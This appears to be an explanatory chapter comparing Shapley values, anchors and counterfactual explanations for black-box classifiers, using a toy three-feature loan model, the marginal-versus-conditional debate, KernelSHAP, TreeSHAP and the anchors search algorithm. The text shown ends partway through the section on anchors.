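# Shapley Values, Anchors and Counterfactual Explanations: Three Ways to Explain a Black-Box Classifier's Decisions

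## What is it to explain one decision of a black-box classifier?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns inputs to classes. A bank may use one to decide which loan applications to approve, and a hospital may use one to sort patients by their risk of a disease. In machine learning, an algorithm searches for a sorting rule that fits past cases with known outcomes, instead of a person writing the rule by hand. The resulting rule can combine hundreds of input variables in ways that even its developers cannot follow. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make such programs understandable, and part of it tries to explain a classifier's decision on a single input.

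Three well-known families of methods explain individual decisions of a classifier. Shapley values divide the prediction among the input variables. Anchors are if-then rules under which the decision almost always stays the same. Counterfactual explanations describe a changed input that the classifier would classify differently. The three methods can explain the same decision in quite different ways, so it helps to be clear about what each one explains.

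Most classifiers first compute a *score*, often an estimate of the probability that the input belongs to a certain class, and then make a decision based on whether the score passes a *threshold*. A bank with a threshold of 0.5 approves an applicant who scores 0.51 and refuses one who scores 0.49. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses scores between −1 and 1 with the threshold at zero, so the sign of the score gives the decision. The *decision boundary* is the line or surface that separates inputs on either side of the threshold. A change to an input can change the score without changing the decision. If an extra thousand in savings lifts an applicant's score from 0.10 to 0.40, the bank still refuses the applicant. Shapley values usually divide up the score, while anchors and counterfactual explanations concern the decision.

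A classifier is a *black box* for anyone who studies it only by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs. Its inner workings may be too complicated to read, as with a large neural network, or an outside vendor may own the model and keep them hidden. Bank supervisors were already worried about black boxes in 2001, when the Basel Committee was preparing to let banks use their own risk models. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, recalls the Committee's warning that a black box that a bank's staff do not understand well gives no confidence in its estimates of default.

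An explanation is *post-hoc* if a separate procedure produces it after the model is trained. Alternatively, a developer can choose a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree, or researchers can study a neural network's internal workings, which is called mechanistic interpretability. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, point out that readable models can often perform as well as opaque ones when the data are well structured and the variables meaningful, which is true of many loan files. Developers still choose opaque models because they perform better on the data at hand, need less manual preparation of the variables, or come ready-made.

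An explanation is *local* if it concerns a single prediction and *global* if it concerns the model's overall behaviour. A variable that matters a great deal across all applicants may play no part in the decision on one of them, and the reverse also happens.

Post-hoc methods that treat the model as a black box follow the same basic procedure, which the textbook chapter *Methods Overview* divides into four steps: take a sample of data, alter it, collect the model's predictions on the altered data, and aggregate the results. Because the procedure needs only inputs and outputs, a bank can replace its neural network with a different model and keep the same explanation method. However, *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) notes that the sample covers only a small part of the possible inputs, so the explanation can vary with the sample.

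### A loan classifier with three features

Real classifiers are too large for anyone to check an explanation by hand. A toy one is more useful for comparing methods. Suppose a bank records three *features*, or input variables, for each applicant, and each is a plain yes or no: a good payment history, a high income, high savings. The classifier approves a loan if the history is good and at least one of the other two is a yes. In symbols:

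approve = history AND (income OR savings)

Three features with two values each make eight possible applicants, and all eight are equally likely.

| Good payment history | High income | High savings | Decision | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | reject | Applicant A |
| no | no | yes | reject | |
| no | yes | no | reject | |
| no | yes | yes | reject | |
| yes | no | no | reject | Applicant B |
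| yes | no | yes | approve | |
| yes | yes | no | approve | |
| yes | yes | yes | approve | |

Half of the applicants have a good history, and only one of those four lacks both income and savings, so the bank approves 3 of the 8. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the output can also serve as a score, with a threshold of 0.5 and an average of 3/8, or 0.375. With only eight points, the counterpart of a smooth boundary is the set of pairs of rows that differ in a single feature and get different decisions. The fourth and last rows are one such pair, since they differ only in payment history.

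Applicant A has none of the three features, and Applicant B has only a good payment history. The bank rejects both, and anyone who can see the rule can work out why. An explanation method, however, has access only to the decisions on the rows it submits. A reader with the full table can check everything such a method produces for A and B.

### Three questions about one decision

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, a common definition that it adopts from earlier work in philosophy and psychology. But an applicant who asks "why did the bank refuse me?" may want to know any of several things. One is how much each feature contributed to the outcome. Shapley values address that with a *feature attribution*, a list with one number per feature. Another is which facts in the file were enough for the refusal, almost regardless of the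 rest. An anchor states such facts as a rule. The applicant may also want to know what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation answers that with an altered file that the bank would have approved.

The division corresponds fairly well to what people ask in practice. Liao and fellow researchers interviewed 20 designers about 16 applications of machine learning and compiled from the interviews more than 50 questions that users ask about AI systems, grouped into nine categories. A later table by Liao and Varshney matches methods to these categories. It lists Shapley-based methods under "Why" and counterfactual methods under "Why Not" and "How to Be That" (how to get a different prediction). Anchors appear under both "Why" and "How to Still Be This" (what could change without affecting the outcome). So the match between questions and methods is loose. A plain "why" could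 call for either an attribution or a rule, and someone has to decide which the person asking had in mind.

Much of the later work on these methods also refers to LIME, an older method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes altered copies of an input and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on them, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the input. The linear model's coefficients can then serve as a feature attribution. *Anchors*, a 2018 paper by the same three researchers, set out to improve on LIME because the reader of a LIME explanation cannot tell which other inputs it applies to.

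An attribution can also be accurate and still leave the person who asked for it unsatisfied. An informant in *Questioning the AI* (2020) described LIME giving a garment's boot cut as the reason it would not sell, and then asked, "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?" She wanted a comparison with a particular alternative, which a list of contributions does not contain. Other informants had the same difficulty with text classifiers, where highlighted keywords gave some idea of how a model had reached its output but not of why it had made an unexpected mistake.

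People want explanations for different purposes. Developers, for example, use them to find faults. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on data held back from training. The accuracy figure gave no sign of a problem, but the explanation of a single prediction showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

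A decision-maker, such as a loan officer or a doctor, has to judge whether to rely on the classifier's output in the case at hand. The affected person typically wants to get a different outcome or contest the one they got, and in the European Union has some legal claim to information about how the decision was made. Official definitions of explainability also differ in whom they serve. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote US regulators, who define it as how an AI approach "uses inputs to produce outputs", and compare this with the OECD's principles, which define it by whether the people affected can understand how the outcome arose. Liao and Varshney add that researchers often developed explanation algorithms for model developers, or with no particular setting in mind. We therefore need evidence to tell whether the explanations these algorithms produce are of any use to a refused applicant.

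### What takes the place of an altered feature

Answering any of these questions requires knowing something about how the classifier behaves when the input is different. Most classifiers need a value for every feature, so if we want to know what the loan classifier would do without information on savings, we can't leave that field blank and have to put some value in it.

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 methods that simulate removing features, including SHAP (the best-known family of Shapley-value methods) and LIME, and catalogued what each one substitutes for the removed features. Some methods insert zero, and others insert a fixed default, such as grey pixels in an image. Others draw replacement values at random from the feature's whole range, from its values in the data, or from its values among cases that resemble the input in the remaining features.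 A few avoid choosing replacement values by training a separate model for every subset of features, which takes a lot of computation.

The *perturbation distribution*, a term from Ribeiro and colleagues' *Anchors* paper, is the distribution from which a method draws its altered inputs. For tabular data, *Anchors* holds fixed the features that a candidate rule mentions and samples the rest of the row as a whole, so the replaced values are at least consistent with one another. A counterfactual search need not draw anything at random, but someone must still decide which altered inputs count as candidates. If every combination of feature values counts, the search may return an applicant who could not exist.

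The loan classifier's decision can depend on how we fill in an unknown feature. Suppose an applicant has a good payment history and a low income, and we treat savings as unknown. The classifier rejects the applicant if we fill in "no" for savings and approves if we fill in "yes". If we draw savings at random from the eight equally likely applicants, it approves half the time.

Suppose the classifier stays the same, but high income and high savings now always go together, and half of all applicants have both. The approval rate for a low-income applicant then depends on how savings are drawn. If they are drawn from all applicants, the rate is still one half, but every approval is for someone with a low income and high savings, and this population contains no such person. If they are drawn only from low-income applicants, the rate is zero.

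Drawing replacement values from everybody is called *marginal* replacement, and drawing them only from cases that match the known features is called *conditional* replacement. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, observe that the two coincide only when the features are independent. Features in real credit files rarely are. Age, time as a customer and account balance tend to rise together, so the two methods can lead to contradictory explanations. Marginal replacement produces combinations unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier has to extrapolate. Conditional replacement avoids such combinations, but it requires an estimate of how every group of features depends on all the others, which is feasible only in special cases.

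Researchers disagree about which defect is worse. Covert and colleagues favour conditional replacement, arguing that only this choice is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. For Shapley values on tree-based models, Sarpong and Commey report that the current recommendation is to use marginal replacement by default and to add the conditional version where the correlation between features is itself meaningful. Part of the dispute seems to be about what the explanation is for. In the example, drawing savings from all applicants shows how the rule handles savings, while drawing them from low-income applicants shows what to expect for a real person whose savings are unknown. Both are reasonable things to want to know, but a user who sees only the finished explanation may not be able to tell which one it addresses.

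The oddity is easy to see in images. To explain why a neural network had labelled a photograph "beagle", Ribeiro and colleagues kept the parts of the dog that the anchor named and covered the rest with other pictures. The results included beagles under water, beagles in the sky and a beagle with a human body, and the network gave "beagle" a probability above 90% for all of them. The researchers call these images bizarre, but learned from them that the network could recognise the breed without legs in the picture. Such images are fair evidence of what the network has learned to detect, but much weaker evidence of how it behaves on the photographs that people actually take. In a table of numbers, a reader would find it harder to notice that the altered inputs differ from real ones.

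The eight equally likely loan applicants are designed to avoid this difficulty. Every combination of features occurs, and each feature is a yes half the time whatever the other two are, so marginal and conditional replacement give the same results. As long as the altered values come from that table, any difference between the three explanations of A's refusal, or of B's, must arise because the methods answer different questions.

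## What does a Shapley value say about a prediction?

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide a joint payout among people who contribute unequally. Dividing the payout fairly is hard because one person's contribution usually depends on who else is taking part.

### Shapley's game

A cooperative game has a set of *players*. A *coalition* is any subset of them, from nobody to the whole group, and a *value function* v assigns to each coalition S the payout v(S) that its members could earn by themselves. Suppose an owner has a workshop where each of two workers can earn 100 a day. The workers earn nothing without the owner, and the owner earns nothing without workers. The owner and one worker earn 100, and all three earn 200.

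A player's *marginal contribution* is the amount by which the payout rises when that player joins. If the three arrive one at a time, the owner adds nothing when first, 100 when second and 200 when last. Shapley averages the marginal contribution over every possible order of arrival. The owner comes first, second and last equally often, so the owner receives 100 and each worker receives 50. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

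Many orders put the same players ahead of player i, so we can group them and write the average as a sum over coalitions:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of players, |S| is the number of players in S, and the sum runs over every coalition S without player i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three players, it is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each one-player coalition and 1/3 for the coalition of the other two.

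Shapley proved that only this division satisfies a short list of axioms, which textbooks now usually give as four. *Efficiency* requires the shares to add up to v(everyone) − v(nobody), so that nothing is left over. *Symmetry* gives equal shares to two players who contribute the same amount to every coalition. The *null player* axiom gives nothing to a player who never changes the payout. *Additivity* concerns two games with the same players: if we add their payouts together, each player's share of the total must equal the sum of that player's shares in the separate games. (In Shapley's original list, which appears in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, a single axiom covers both efficiency and null players.)

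### Features as players

The paper on the software package *shapr* (2025) credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with first using this framework to explain a model's predictions, in 2010. It became popular under the name SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave to their version. They considered explanations of the form

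g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if we know the value of feature i and 0 if we don't. They showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of this form, and argued that the coefficients ought to be Shapley values.

We treat the features as players in a game. A coalition is a set of features, and its worth is the model's average output when those features keep the applicant's values and the rest vary. The empty coalition is worth the average output over everybody, which is 3/8 for the loan classifier. The full coalition is worth the actual output for the applicant, which is 0 for both A and B.

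For the coalitions in between, we have to count applicants. If we know only that A has a low income, approval requires a good history and high savings, and a quarter of low-income applicants have both. If we know only that B has a good history, approval requires a high income or high savings, and three quarters of applicants with a good history have at least one of these.

| Known features | Value for Applicant A | Value for Applicant B |
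|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| history | 0 | 3/4 |
| income | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| savings | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| history and income | 0 | 1/2 |
| history and savings | 0 | 1/2 |
| income and savings | 0 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 |

If we learn A's payment history first, the expected output drops from 3/8 to 0, a contribution of −3/8. If we learn it second, after either income or savings, the expected output drops from 1/4 to 0. If we learn it last, the expected output is already 0 and doesn't change. Each position occurs in two of the six orders, so the Shapley value of payment history is the average of −3/8, −1/4 and 0, which is −5/24. The same procedure gives −2/24 each for income and savings.

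For B, here are all six orders in full, in eighths:

| Order in which we learn the features | History | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| history, income, savings | +3/8 | −2/8 | −4/8 |
| history, savings, income | +3/8 | −4/8 | −2/8 |
| income, history, savings | +2/8 | −1/8 | −4/8 |
| savings, history, income | +2/8 | −4/8 | −1/8 |
| income, savings, history | 0 | −1/8 | −2/8 |
| savings, income, history | 0 | −2/8 | −1/8 |
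| Average (the Shapley value) | +5/24 | −7/24 | −7/24 |

Every row adds up to −3/8, so the averages do too. A's three values also add up to −3/8. The bank used the same rule and made the same decision for both applicants, but the two explanations are quite different. A's poor history counts most against A. B's good history counts in B's favour, while income and savings count equally against B.

### What the numbers add up to

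Shapley values divide the gap between a prediction and a baseline among the features, and they add up to exactly that gap. LIME's coefficients are not guaranteed to do so.

The baseline determines what the explanation compares the applicant with. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, read a set of Shapley values as the answer to "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where f(x) is the prediction and E(f(x)) the average prediction. They add that the data may contain no case with the average output. The loan classifier, for example, outputs only 0 or 1, so no applicant gets the average of 3/8. An applicant who wants to know why a neighbour got a loan is looking for a comparison with that neighbour instead of the average.

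Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest a different baseline, in which a refused applicant is compared with a reference person who has the same unchangeable features, such as age. Those features then get a value of zero, and the whole gap between the two predictions is divided among features the applicant could change. But somebody has to pick the reference person, and the values depend on that choice.

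SHAP usually explains a classifier's score, so its values can be favourable overall even when the decision is not. Suppose a bank has an average score of 0.30 and an approval threshold of 0.50. An applicant who scores 0.40 is refused, yet the Shapley values add up to +0.10 because the applicant scored above average. Anyone who reads these values as reasons for the refusal will be confused. The values also depend on the scale used for the score. Many classifiers compute log odds (the logarithm of the odds of belonging to the class) before converting them to a probability, and contributions that add up on one scale do not add up on the other.

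A Shapley value also does not measure the effect of changing a feature. B's income has a value of −7/24, but a high income would move B's output from 0 to 1. A's history has a value of −5/24, but a good history would not change A's output, since A would then have the same file as B. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives cases in which a feature that is irrelevant to the prediction has a non-zero value.

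Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single feature. Suppose the score is 2 − (x − 1)², and x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average score is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, so the Shapley value of x is +2, the entire gap between that score and the average. Any change in x would lower this person's score, though they might conclude from the positive Shapley value that a higher x would raise it.

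### How much the axioms justify

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four axioms, and people often defend SHAP on this ground. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) proved that the value is still unique if we impose the axioms only on the game at hand and the games we can build from its subgames. But the theorem takes the value function as given, and we have to accept the axioms.

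Efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom are hard to object to. Additivity is less obvious, and Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without it, we could divide the gap in other ways, such as equally among all features that make any difference. Applicant A would then get −3/24 for each feature instead of −5/24, −2/24 and −2/24, and the other three axioms would still hold.

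Additivity makes sense for a linear model with independent features. Each feature's Shapley value is then its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its mean, whereas the equal split would give every feature the same share whatever its coefficient. Kumar and colleagues argue that for models that are not sums, Shapley values are as uninformative as the equal split. Their example is a model that multiplies together independent features, each with a mean of zero. If we know all features but one, the expected output is still zero, so every feature gets the same share. With two features whose values are 1 and 100, the output is 100 and each feature gets 50.

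How damaging this is depends on what the Shapley values are used for. An equal division of the credit seems reasonable, because neither factor can move the expected output without the other. But it is a poor guide to which feature would change the output most if altered, which is the use Kumar and colleagues have in mind.

Lundberg and Lee used a different list of properties. *Local accuracy* corresponds to efficiency. *Missingness* gives zero to a feature that is absent from the input. *Consistency* requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every situation. They claimed that only Shapley values satisfy all three, which would make symmetry redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample in a model that multiplies three features, each 0 or 1, applied to an input where all three are 1, in a population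 where a 1 is very rare. If we always reveal the features in the same order, the last one gets nearly all the credit. These attributions satisfy all three properties but differ from the Shapley values, which are equal for the three features. Adding symmetry back as a requirement fixes the claim.

Sundararajan and Najmi's main objection is more serious. There are many ways to turn a model into a game, each with its own Shapley values, so they consider the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a reason for choosing any one of them. The axioms hold for the value function v, but users care about the model f. For example, a feature the model never reads is a null player in some of these games but not in others.

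### Two ways to value a coalition

Everything above assumed that the three features are independent. Suppose again that high income and high savings always go together, that half of the applicants have both, and that payment history is still independent of them. The bank now approves one applicant in four.

Suppose also that a second bank uses a simpler rule that never looks at savings:

approve = history AND income

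In this population the two banks make the same decision about every applicant. We can compute B's Shapley values for each bank with marginal replacement (from everybody) and with conditional replacement (from matching applicants only). Work on Shapley values usually calls the marginal method *interventional* and the conditional method *observational* (or conditional).

| Rule and value function | History | Income | Savings |
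|---|---|---|---|
| First bank, marginal | +4/24 | −5/24 | −5/24 |
| Second bank, marginal | +3/24 | −9/24 | 0 |
| Either bank, conditional | +2/24 | −4/24 | −4/24 |

All three rows add up to −6/24, the gap between a refusal and the new average of 1/4, so we can't use efficiency to choose between them. The marginal values correctly give zero to savings at the second bank. However, they differ between the two banks even though the banks make the same decision about every real applicant, because they depend on how each rule handles people with a low income and high savings, who don't exist. The conditional values are the same for both banks, as one might want. But they count B's savings toward the refusal even at the bank that never looked at them, because knowing B's savings is enough to know B's income.

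Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but to make the computation manageable they assumed that features were independent, so their general-purpose method calculated the marginal version. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued on causal grounds that SHAP should be defined with the marginal version. They reasoned that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world, so to find the effect of one input we should set its value and leave the others alone. Setting the income field does not change the savings field. If we condition on income instead, we mix its effect with the effects of the inputs that tend to accompany it. They warned other researchers against "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

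Sundararajan and Najmi reached a similar view of conditional values with data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of the ten variables, but the other seven also had non-zero conditional values. They also found a problem with rare values. If each of a patient's measurements is unique in the data, any one of them identifies the patient, so whichever feature comes first in an order is assigned the whole gap. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same share, no matter what the model does. Grouping similar patients together reduces the problem, but there is no obvious rule for how similar they should be. Sundararajan and Najmi preferred a *baseline* version, which takes all unknown values from one reference input, and proved a uniqueness result for it that applies to the model itself.

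Kumar and colleagues criticized both sides. Conditional values depend on which features we count as players, as the loan example shows. If we leave out savings, B's conditional values are +3/24 for history and −9/24 for income. If we add savings, which in this population is an exact copy of income, history drops to +2/24 and income and savings together get −8/24, even though no decision has changed. Two auditors could therefore report different figures for the influence of a protected characteristic because one of them also listed a close proxy for it.

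Kumar and colleagues object to marginal values because they rely on impossible inputs, such as a random value for a feature that is always the product of two others. They cite work by Slack and colleagues, who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated against real people but showed no bias on the unrealistic inputs that SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

Within months, a group that included Lundberg and Lee replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), arguing that the right choice depends on the application. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the features to their averages one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was nearly inevitable for a linear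 model, where a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how much the log odds change when the feature is set to its mean. The experiment confirms that marginal values describe the model, but it is weaker evidence about what helps applicants, who can't change some features, such as their age.

Chen and colleagues' second experiment favoured conditional values. They took gene activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one of several correlated variables and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped in favour of a correlated one. A biologist looking for causes wants to find those genes. They also showed that a different linear model,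 the elastic net, spreads weight across correlated genes, which makes the choice of value function less important.

In a third example, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model did not use body mass index, but the conditional Shapley values still gave it some importance. Janzing and colleagues would call that a mistake, but such a value could be the most useful number in the explanation for someone checking whether a lender's model relies on stand-ins for a prohibited characteristic.

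I think the distinction in Chen and colleagues' title holds up reasonably well, but it has not settled the matter.

Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, call the conditional version standard, while Günther and colleagues (2026) use the interventional version and call it widely used. *shapr*'s developers warn that marginal values can mislead when features are strongly dependent. *InstaSHAP* (2025) also criticises marginal values, along with baseline values, for overemphasising the model's algebra at the expense of the data's statistics.

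*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) tries to avoid the choice between marginal and conditional values by using knowledge of which features cause which. The resulting values equal the marginal ones if a common cause explains the correlation between two features, and the conditional ones if the features influence each other. This method requires a causal diagram, which a bank may not have.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the data into regions where the two versions nearly agree, and explains each prediction within its own region. In the loan example, we could separate the applicants with high income and savings from those with neither. Within each group, income and savings no longer vary, so the disagreement disappears. But the bank refuses everyone in Applicant B's group, so the average output there is 0, the gap is 0, and all of B's Shapley values are 0. The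 two versions agree because the baseline has changed, and B learns nothing about the refusal.

### Computing the values

The exact formula requires the value of every coalition, and n features form 2ⁿ coalitions, so 30 features form more than a billion. Each value is an average over many model outputs. The simplest shortcut is to sample some of the orders at random and average each feature's contribution over them.

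KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any model and usually needs fewer model outputs than sampling orders does for the same accuracy. It starts by choosing a set of coalitions. For each one, it keeps the known features at the applicant's values, fills in the others from *background data* (a set of reference inputs), and averages the model's outputs. It then fits the linear function g from above to these averages by weighted least squares. The weight of a coalition with s of the n features is

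(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty and the full coalition the weight is infinite, which forces the fit to match the baseline and the prediction exactly.

With three features, the six remaining coalitions each have a weight of 1/3. Fitting the function to Applicant A's column in the table of coalition values gives −5/24, −2/24 and −2/24, the same values as averaging over orders. But the function fits the individual coalitions only roughly, because a sum of separate contributions can't reproduce a rule in which the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, when only A's history is known, the function predicts 9/24 − 5/24 = 4/24, but the true value is 0.

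With more features, the weights become very uneven. With 15 features, a coalition of one has a weight of 1/15 and a coalition of seven has a weight of 1/25,740. A program that can evaluate only some of the coalitions can therefore start with the smallest and the largest. LIME uses the same kind of regression, but its designers chose the weights by judgement. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues trace the underlying least-squares result to Charnes and colleagues in 1988. When KernelSHAP uses only a sample of coalitions, its estimates contain some random error.

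TreeSHAP (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*) is faster but works only for decision trees and models that add up many trees, which are common in credit scoring. The loan rule can be written as a small tree that checks history first, then income, then savings, and stops as soon as the decision is clear. Suppose we know only B's income. At the history question we don't know which branch to take, so we follow both and give each a weight of one half, the share of applicants who go that way. The "no" branch ends in a rejection. On the "yes" branch, B's low income leads to the savings question, where we split again. Approval gets a total weight of 1/4, as in the table.

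Doing this separately for every coalition would still take exponential time. TreeSHAP goes through the tree once and tracks what proportion of all coalitions reaches each leaf. Because of additivity, the values for the whole model are the sums of the values for the trees. The running time is proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the maximum depth. For 100 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, that is 80,000 units of work per prediction, whether the data have 30 features or 300. An earlier paper, *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), contrasts this approach with older methods that follow the decision path down the tree, which amounts to using a single order of the features instead of averaging over all orders.

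It is less clear which version of the Shapley value the original TreeSHAP computes. Kumar and colleagues class it as conditional, but note that it cannot credit features that the trees don't use, because the trees hold no information about them. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that the method implicitly assumes "the distribution generated by the tree". There is also an interventional TreeSHAP, and Janzing and colleagues note that the tree explainer in the SHAP software was changed to fit their argument. Two analysts who report "SHAP values" for the same trees may therefore have computed different quantities.

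Conditional values take a lot of computation because there are many coalitions and the dependence between features has to be estimated for each one. Training a separate regression model for each coalition tends to give the most accurate results, but it is slow and has been impractical for large neural networks. Olsen and Christensen avoid this training by using TabPFN, a neural network that other researchers trained in advance on more than 100 million artificial datasets. Given a table of examples, TabPFN can make predictions for new rows without further training. For each coalition, Olsen and Christensen give it the known features and the outputs of the model they want to explain, and it estimates the expected output.

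The tests used five real datasets and simulated data with eight features, for which the true Shapley values could be calculated. TabPFN was the most accurate method in most cases, particularly when the model's output varied smoothly. For models with abrupt jumps, tree-based estimators did slightly better but took much longer. In the simulation, methods that assumed a bell-shaped distribution kept an advantage, as expected, because the data had that distribution.

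Olsen and Christensen still evaluated all 2ⁿ coalitions, so they used only datasets with few features. With TabPFN, each coalition takes less computation, but the number of coalitions stays the same, so a lender with hundreds of variables would have to combine it with sampling.

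## What does an anchor say about a prediction?

An anchor is an if-then rule that is true of the applicant and nearly guarantees the decision. It shows which other applicants the bank would refuse for the same reasons, whereas B's Shapley values show only how much each feature moved the score. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin looked for the shortest such rule in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), but in their 2018 paper they looked for the one that applies to the most inputs.

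### Rules, precision and coverage

A rule is a list of conditions joined by "and". Each condition concerns one feature, such as "income is not high" or, for a text, "the word 'good' is present". Ribeiro and colleagues judge a rule R for an input x by two quantities:

precision(R) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies R )

coverage(R) = P( z satisfies R )

Here f is the classifier and z is a random input from the perturbation distribution. Precision is how often an input that satisfies the rule gets the same decision as x, and coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule.

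Applicant B has a good history but neither a high income nor high savings. Eight rules are true of B, including the empty rule, which has no conditions and so applies to everybody.

| Rule | Applicants it applies to | Of these, refused | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 8 | 5 | 5/8 | 1 |
| history good | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| income not high | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| savings not high | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
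| history good and income not high | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| history good and savings not high | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| income not high and savings not high | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |

"Income not high" is not enough for a refusal, because one of the four applicants without a high income has a good history and high savings and gets the loan. Adding "savings not high" removes this exception. B's full description has no exceptions either, but it applies only to B. So B's anchor is "income not high and savings not high", with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/4.

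Adding a condition to an anchor never raises its coverage. It usually raises the precision, but adding "history good" lowers it from 5/8 to 1/4, because a good history makes a refusal less likely.

Applicant A's anchor is "history not good", with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/2. B's anchor is also true of A, who has neither a high income nor high savings, but it covers only half as many applicants, so the method prefers the rule about history. A therefore doesn't learn that the other two features were also enough for a refusal, and that the bank would still refuse A with a good payment history. An anchor identifies conditions under which the decision stays the same, but it doesn't show what happens when those conditions no longer hold.

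### How precise is precise enough?

For a real classifier we can't list every input, so we have to estimate the precision from a sample. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore look for the rule that solves

maximise coverage(R) subject to P( precision(R) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The threshold τ limits how many exceptions the rule may have. The parameter δ is the risk we accept that an unlucky sample makes the rule look better than it is. The original settings are τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05.

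The explanation depends on τ. If we lowered τ to 0.7, "income not high" and "savings not high" would each qualify as an anchor for B. At 0.6, the empty rule would also qualify, because the bank refuses 5/8 of all applicants.

Empty anchors also occur in practice. The documentation of Alibi, a software library that builds on the code of Ribeiro and colleagues, describes them as typical of very imbalanced data. Suppose a bank refuses 97% of applicants. If τ is 0.95, the empty rule is already precise enough, so a refused applicant could receive an explanation with no conditions, and would learn only that the bank refuses nearly everyone.

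### Searching for the rule

With n features there are 2ⁿ rules to consider, as many as there are coalitions in the Shapley formula. Access to the model's inner workings doesn't make the problem easy. Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* that finding the most precise rule of a limited length is NP-hard even if the classifier is a decision tree, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

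Anchors builds rules one condition at a time. It starts with the empty rule and forms every rule that adds one condition that the input satisfies. It then estimates each candidate's precision by drawing altered inputs that satisfy the rule and checking how often the classifier makes the same decision.

Each check requires a call to the classifier, so we want to avoid checking poor candidates more than necessary. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice of which candidates to check as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines. Each candidate rule is a machine (an "arm"), and each altered input is a pull that scores 1 if the decision stays the same and 0 if it changes. The arm's average score is the rule's precision.

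An existing bandit algorithm called KL-LUCB decides which candidate rules to sample. It keeps a confidence interval around each rule's estimated precision. At every step it draws one more sample for the rule with the highest estimate and one for whichever other rule has the highest upper bound. It stops when the second rule's upper bound is no more than ε above the first rule's lower bound, and chooses the first. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's precision is within ε of the most precise candidate's. The original setting is ε = 0.1.

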